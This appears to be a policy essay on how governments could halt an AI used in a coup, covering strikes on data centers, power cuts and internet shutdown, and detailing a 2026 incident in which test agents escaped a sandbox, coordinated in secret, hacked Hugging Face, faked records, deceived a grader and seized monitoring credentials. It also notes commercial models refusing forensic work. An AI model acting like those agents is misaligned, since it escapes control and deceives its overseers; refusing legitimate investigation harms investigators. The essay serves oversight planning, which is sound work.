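### Stopping an AI that somebody needs this week

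The simulation measures how long a country would have to wait to get an AI, but a group in the middle of a coup already has one and needs to keep it running. Several of the findings therefore have very different implications for a coup.

A strike that causes a seven-month delay would be nearly worthless for deterring a superpower that will keep trying for decades, but it could defeat a coup. If the group seizing power needs three more days to secure control, the delay is about 70 times as long as the time it needs.

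The best targets would also be different in a coup. Bombing chip factories gains the most time in the simulation, but it would have no effect on a coup already under way, because the group wouldn't need new chips. The only targets worth striking would be the data centers running the group's AI.

Concentrating the surviving chips is also harder in three days, because somebody has to take over other companies' machines, install the AI and get it working on unfamiliar hardware. A company head couldn't make rivals cooperate before taking power. A president might be able to, and could have moved most of the country's compute into one project months earlier on national security grounds.

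The striker would probably need to hit fewer sites than in the simulation, since no company controls all the country's compute. But it would have to destroy a larger share of the group's compute. A research program that lost 90 percent of its compute would slow down, while a group attempting a coup might need only the remaining tenth to finish.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group has ten equal data centers and an attack has a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others.

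| Data centers the group needs to finish | Chance that enough survive |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.2% |

A group directing a large robot army by remote control might need five data centers, while one that only has to keep sending false messages to a few hundred commanders might manage with one. The number could also fall during the takeover as the group finishes the hardest work, so a strike that would have succeeded on the first day might fail on the third.

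A second attack on the surviving sites, again with a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, would cut the chance that at least one site was still running from 65 percent to about 10 percent. But the striker would have to find out quickly which sites had survived. Plotters would keep their outages secret, unlike Amazon, which published its outages because it had customers to inform. Satellites that can detect heat from the cooling equipment might show which sites were still working.

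Copied weights would be harder to eliminate. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, a ten-gigabit connection could send them to another site in under half an hour. A single cabinet of AI chips might then be enough to run the model. With one cabinet, the group could still ask its AI for advice or have it attack a few computer systems, but it couldn't run a million copies at once unless it had secured other large sites in advance. The copied weights would therefore be more useful if the plot still needed the AI's knowledge than if it needed the labor of many copies.

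Drones and robots that carry their own chips could also keep fighting without the data centers, at least until they needed repairs or new instructions.

### Cutting the power

Officials might order a power cut sooner than a bombing because a power cut is easier to undo, but backup generators could delay its effect.

Suppose a site has enough diesel for 48 hours, and the group needs three days to take over. Officials would have to cut the power within the first day and keep fuel trucks away for the generators to run dry in time. If they took half a day to notice the coup, they would have only half a day to decide. A method that stopped the site in half a day would give them two days. Cutting the power would work much faster at a site like Microsoft's near Atlanta, which has no backup for its AI chips.

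The UAE fire suggests getting around the generators by sending people to switch them off. Amazon's staff probably cooperated with the firefighters there, but a site guarded by plotters might require a police assault, and a small team might have trouble finding and disabling every generator. Damaging the cooling equipment outside could be easier. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists cooling systems, transformers and generators as components whose loss can take a large cluster offline.

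Some companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by building a dedicated power plant beside the data center. Brookings finds that American developers are doing this faster than developers in most other major economies. If the plant burned gas from a pipeline, closing the pipeline could stop it, unless the site had stored another fuel. Officials would need to know in advance which kind of site they were dealing with.

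A group that controlled a government could also protect its sites with reinforced buildings, jamming equipment and air defenses. Brookings warns that these measures are expensive and may not reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. They could still be worth the money to a group that needed protection for only three days.

### Electromagnetic pulse and internet shutdown

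Both methods would affect far more than the group's own data centers. In 2025, RAND assessed them as last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world, and was doubtful about relying on either.

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines across a large region. It would be a poor choice against a group with ten known data centers, because it could black out hospitals and cut off the officials trying to organize resistance while leaving the group's shielded equipment intact. Conventional missiles could hit the ten buildings with far less harm to everyone else. A pulse would make more sense if the AI had spread to more machines than anyone could identify, but by then the AI might also be running in countries the pulse didn't reach.

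Shutting down the internet would leave data centers computing, but it could separate the AI from systems it had hacked and from robots that depended on its instructions. However, thousands of companies run the internet's networks, and no single switch turns them all off. Opponents of a coup also need communications, as Erdoğan did in Turkey.

A narrower version is to cut only the cables serving the group's data centers. This could work within hours if the striker knew where all the cables ran. The group might stay connected through satellites or a private network, but that connection would have much less capacity, so the group could direct fewer robots and attack fewer targets.

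### Striking after the takeover

Even if a seizure of power could be over in days, striking the data centers afterward would be useless only if the new ruler no longer needed them.

In the opening section's hidden case, the takeover took three days and the strike came on day four, a day too late to prevent it. But suppose the ruler polices the country with robots directed from those data centers, and needs another 60 days to recruit enough loyal people to replace them. The strike would then come 59 days before the ruler could do without the AI. This is a serious weakness in the reply about speed, provided that someone outside the group still commands forces able to reach the sites.

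The outage also has to last long enough for the ruler's opponents to use it. In the Turkish coup attempt, crowds and forces loyal to the government won within a night. But if a ruler had already imprisoned opposition leaders and disarmed the police, the opposition's supporters might need weeks to organize. An outage like the one in the Gulf would probably give them enough time, but a remote shutdown that the ruler's technicians reversed after six hours probably wouldn't.

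A late strike would achieve much less if human soldiers had already accepted the ruler. It would also do more harm to everyone else. If hospitals, banks and the electricity grid had come to depend on the ruler's AI, destroying it could cause a disaster that the ruler would blame on the attacker.

Meanwhile, the ruler could copy the AI to more sites and take over other companies' chips. A foreign power might respond by hitting new sites as they opened, as in the simulation's maximal scenario, but it would have to keep this up for months and risk retaliation with each strike. A rebel air unit would probably get only one attempt before the ruler grounded its aircraft or arrested its crews, so it would need to know which data centers the regime couldn't do without.

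## What AI companies' incidents show about detection and shutdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders can measure how long dangerous activity on a frontier company's own machines went unnoticed, although nobody was trying to seize power. A month earlier, the US government had made Anthropic cut off access to its most capable models, which shows roughly how fast a willing company can obey such an order.

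### Eleven and a half days

OpenAI ran the test, which measured hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and left off the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and many agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

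Most of the times in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The time the attack ended comes from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's account by the security firm noze.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Days since agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the open internet | 12:06 a.m., July 8 | 0 |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's internal systems | 4:38 a.m., July 11 | 3.2 |
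| The attack ends after Hugging Face cuts network access | 2:14 p.m., July 13 | 5.6 |
| A security tool alerts OpenAI | 12:03 p.m., July 19 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI starts stopping the test | 5:37 p.m., July 19 | 11.7 |

Detection therefore came 11.5 days after the first breach and 8.3 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In the opening section's hidden case, the whole takeover lasted three days.

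Even these figures make OpenAI's detection look better than it was. By July 19, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research computers, and the security tool's alert that day was about those break-ins, not Hugging Face. If the agents had left those computers alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the attack.

### Warnings that didn't stop the agents

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July 19. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, about a day after agents had gained administrator rights over a shared software service, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. They may have found it hard to recognize an emergency because the agents were supposed to be hacking.

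On July 5, after the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders hadn't understood that the agents were coordinating, so they repaired the weaknesses they had found and allowed the tests to resume.

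If we count from late June, detection took about a day and the decision to stop the test took another 22 days, so better sensors wouldn't have helped much on June 27. The delay is close to the 23 days in the opening section's ambiguous case, though the comparison is imperfect because the agents hadn't yet attacked Hugging Face in June and used new methods in July.

### An alarm that stops the work by default

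OpenAI has since expanded its use of software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would then have come by early on July 10, cutting the detection delay from 11.5 days to at most about 2.2.

This is a company's claim about how its new system would have handled an incident the company had already studied closely. The agents were also easy to catch because their written reasoning was highly explicit when they tried to deceive the test's automatic grader. An AI that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

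The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. OpenAI says it saw attempts to falsify tool use but that none of them affected the logs its monitors read.

The new rules for responding to an alert may matter more than the monitor. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system detects something concerning. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. On June 27, the test kept running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rules, staff would have been expected to pause it within about an hour unless they could show that it was safe.

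This is pre-delegation for an action that is easy to undo, since a mistaken pause usually wastes some research time. Too many mistaken pauses could still weaken the rule. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand, a run of 50,000 would produce 50 false alarms, and tired staff might start looking for reasons to dismiss them.

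### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face reacted much faster than OpenAI, although it isn't clear exactly when it noticed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, says the company detected the break-in "earlier this week", which suggests July 13. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on July 11. On either account, Hugging Face detected the attack and shut the agents out within about two and a half days, finishing almost six days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

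Hugging Face might have responded even faster on a weekday. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and nobody connected the warnings from several security tools in time. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Detection by victims is valuable because plotters can't switch it off. A company head may control all monitoring inside the company, but not the monitoring at a bank, ministry or air base that the company's AI attacks.

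But a victim who notices an attack may not know who is behind it. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which AI model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. During its own investigation, OpenAI found some credentials, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them, which was how OpenAI learned that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

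It therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its source, and the company responsible supplied much of the evidence. Someone plotting to seize power wouldn't have come forward. But Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, so its investigators might have identified the source alone, and they had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Nobody can order a strike on the right data center until they know whose AI is attacking, so the detection delay has to include the time needed to find out.

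Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI to help them read more than 17,000 recorded actions, but leading commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. This problem would be worse during a coup, when a government investigating an AI company might find that its best analysis tools come from that company. The government would need a capable model of its own, ready before the emergency.

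### If the company's leaders were the plotters

At OpenAI, everyone with authority over the agents wanted to know what the agents were doing. But leaders planning to seize power could exempt their project from monitoring, send its alerts to a loyal employee, or switch the monitor off. In the AI Futures Project's story about a company head, the plot begins with a conversation with an unmonitored model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be useless in such cases, because no alert would reach anyone willing to act on it.

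The agents at OpenAI also weren't trying very hard to hide from people. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over one message board, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. A group planning a coup would tell its AI to be discreet. The AI might also attack the monitoring directly. On July 19, after the alarm had gone off, the agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

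These differences all suggest that detecting a real plot from inside a company could take much longer than 11.5 days, or might never happen.

However, an attempt to take over a state would be far larger than this operation, in which the agents broke into parts of one company and a few accounts elsewhere. It would have more victims, and any of them might notice. As an invented example, suppose a plot has to break into ten organizations and each has a 20 percent chance of noticing on the first day. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If the AI is good enough to cut each organization's chance to 2 percent, the total falls to about 18 percent. It could fall further if all ten rely on the same security software.

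A plot that depended on persuasion or a secret loyalty might have no victims of this kind until it was nearly complete. The incident at OpenAI is therefore better evidence about a coup by hacking than about the other routes.

### Shutting down a model without shutting down the company

OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert, on a Sunday. In the meantime the agents broke further into its systems, read hundreds of stored passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account.

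Stopping the model took much longer than stopping the test:

- **July 20.** OpenAI blocked the test from running at all.
- **July 23.** Staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights.
- **July 25.** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself and of others derived from it.
- **July 29.** OpenAI shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had missed and which was still handling a little traffic.

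OpenAI owned the machines, employed the engineers and wanted the model stopped, but a version was still running ten days after the alert. The company was also preserving evidence and trying to keep the rest of its research going, and it could probably have moved faster in an emergency. But officials trying to stop a company against its will would know less about where the copies were running, and the company's staff might mislead them.

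Cutting the power to a data center avoids this search because it stops everything in the building, including any copy that nobody knew about. It also stops the work of every uninvolved customer. Finding and stopping only the dangerous model might take days, while shutting down the whole site could take hours if officials could also cut its backup power. OpenAI is developing tools that would let staff find and halt tests across the company by the type of test or agent, which could make the selective method nearly as fast. But if the plotters ran the company, they would control those tools.

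### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government cited national security. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5, a version without some of the safeguards, was for selected institutions. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

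Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access, but didn't say when it finished. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported at 5:22 p.m. Washington time the next day that both models were off for all customers. Anthropic therefore took at most 24 hours to comply, and probably less.

Restoring access to the models took far longer. By June 27 the government had allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on the evening of June 30, 18 days after ordering them, and customers began to regain Fable 5 on July 1, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

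The government gave Anthropic little evidence for the order. Anthropic understood that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but the letter gave no details and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic thought the weakness was minor and the order was a mistake, but it obeyed at once. Fortune (2026) called the order the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations to date. It is unclear how long officials had debated the order beforehand, so the case shows only how long the result took after the order was given.

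A government that suspected a company head of plotting to seize power might send a similar letter long before it was ready to bomb a data center. But if the company were innocent, losing its best product for 18 days would harm it badly.

The letter would do little to stop a real plot, though. As Anthropic describes it, the order concerned who could use the models, not whether the chips ran or who held the weights. A company head could cut off every customer, announce full compliance, and use the freed computing power for the plot. Officials who wanted to stop the AI would have to order the computers shut down and then check that they were off, for example by measuring the site's electricity use.

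A draft bill from July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Such clear authority could remove some of the legal argument that would otherwise delay a response to a suspicious company. Somebody would still have to detect the plot, and a company head already committing treason could ignore the order until police arrived or the power went off.

The secretary's power to shut down AI companies could make things worse in a self-coup. The president can dismiss any secretary who tries to use it against the White House. A president seizing power might also have the secretary shut down companies whose AI was helping the opposition. A law meant to cover this case would need to give a court or another body outside the president's control a quick way to block a shutdown order, and perhaps to issue one.

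### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. For the investigation of the July attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, first arrived at OpenAI on July 29, ten days after the alert and more than two weeks after the attack had ended. Evaluators already there could have started on the first day, and might have questioned the June 27 decision to let the test continue.

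They could do this only if they saw the right information. In July, OpenAI decided what the visitors would investigate. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own computers or the company's response. They visited for six days in total and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for its openness and for sharing more than they had first asked for. A company head who was plotting to seize power would give evaluators a narrower remit that left out the computers used in the plot.

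The volume of material is another obstacle. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which is reasonable when investigating an accident. But if the company's AI might be secretly loyal to its chief executive, the evaluators would need another developer's model to read the evidence.

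Their report came out on August 26, 38 days after the alert. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. These limits protect trade secrets, as do Anthropic's redactions to METR's acceleration estimate. A public report can still lead to better safeguards, but a coup could be over long before one appeared.

For detection, the right to warn someone immediately matters more than the right to publish. An evaluator who saw that a model was obeying one person's secret instructions would need to be able to call a named official that day, without asking the company first. The company could still edit the public report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected how they handled drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions.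 Evaluators who depended on the company's goodwill might feel the same pressure when deciding whether to call about an ambiguous sign. A legal duty to report certain signs would make that decision easier.

Evaluators could also confirm to an outside office every day that they can still see every large computing job. If the company locked them out, the confirmations would stop and the office would know within a day, even if the evaluators had never learned what the company was hiding. The confirmations would reveal no trade secrets, so the company would have little reason to redact them. A lockout could have an innocent cause, such as a contract dispute, so it wouldn't justify bombing a data center, but it could justify sending inspectors the same day.

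The arrangement works less well if the plotter is the head of state, because the official who receives the warning may be part of the plot. Evaluators would then also need to be able to warn legislators, judges or state governors, and some of those officials would need to know what they were allowed to do next.
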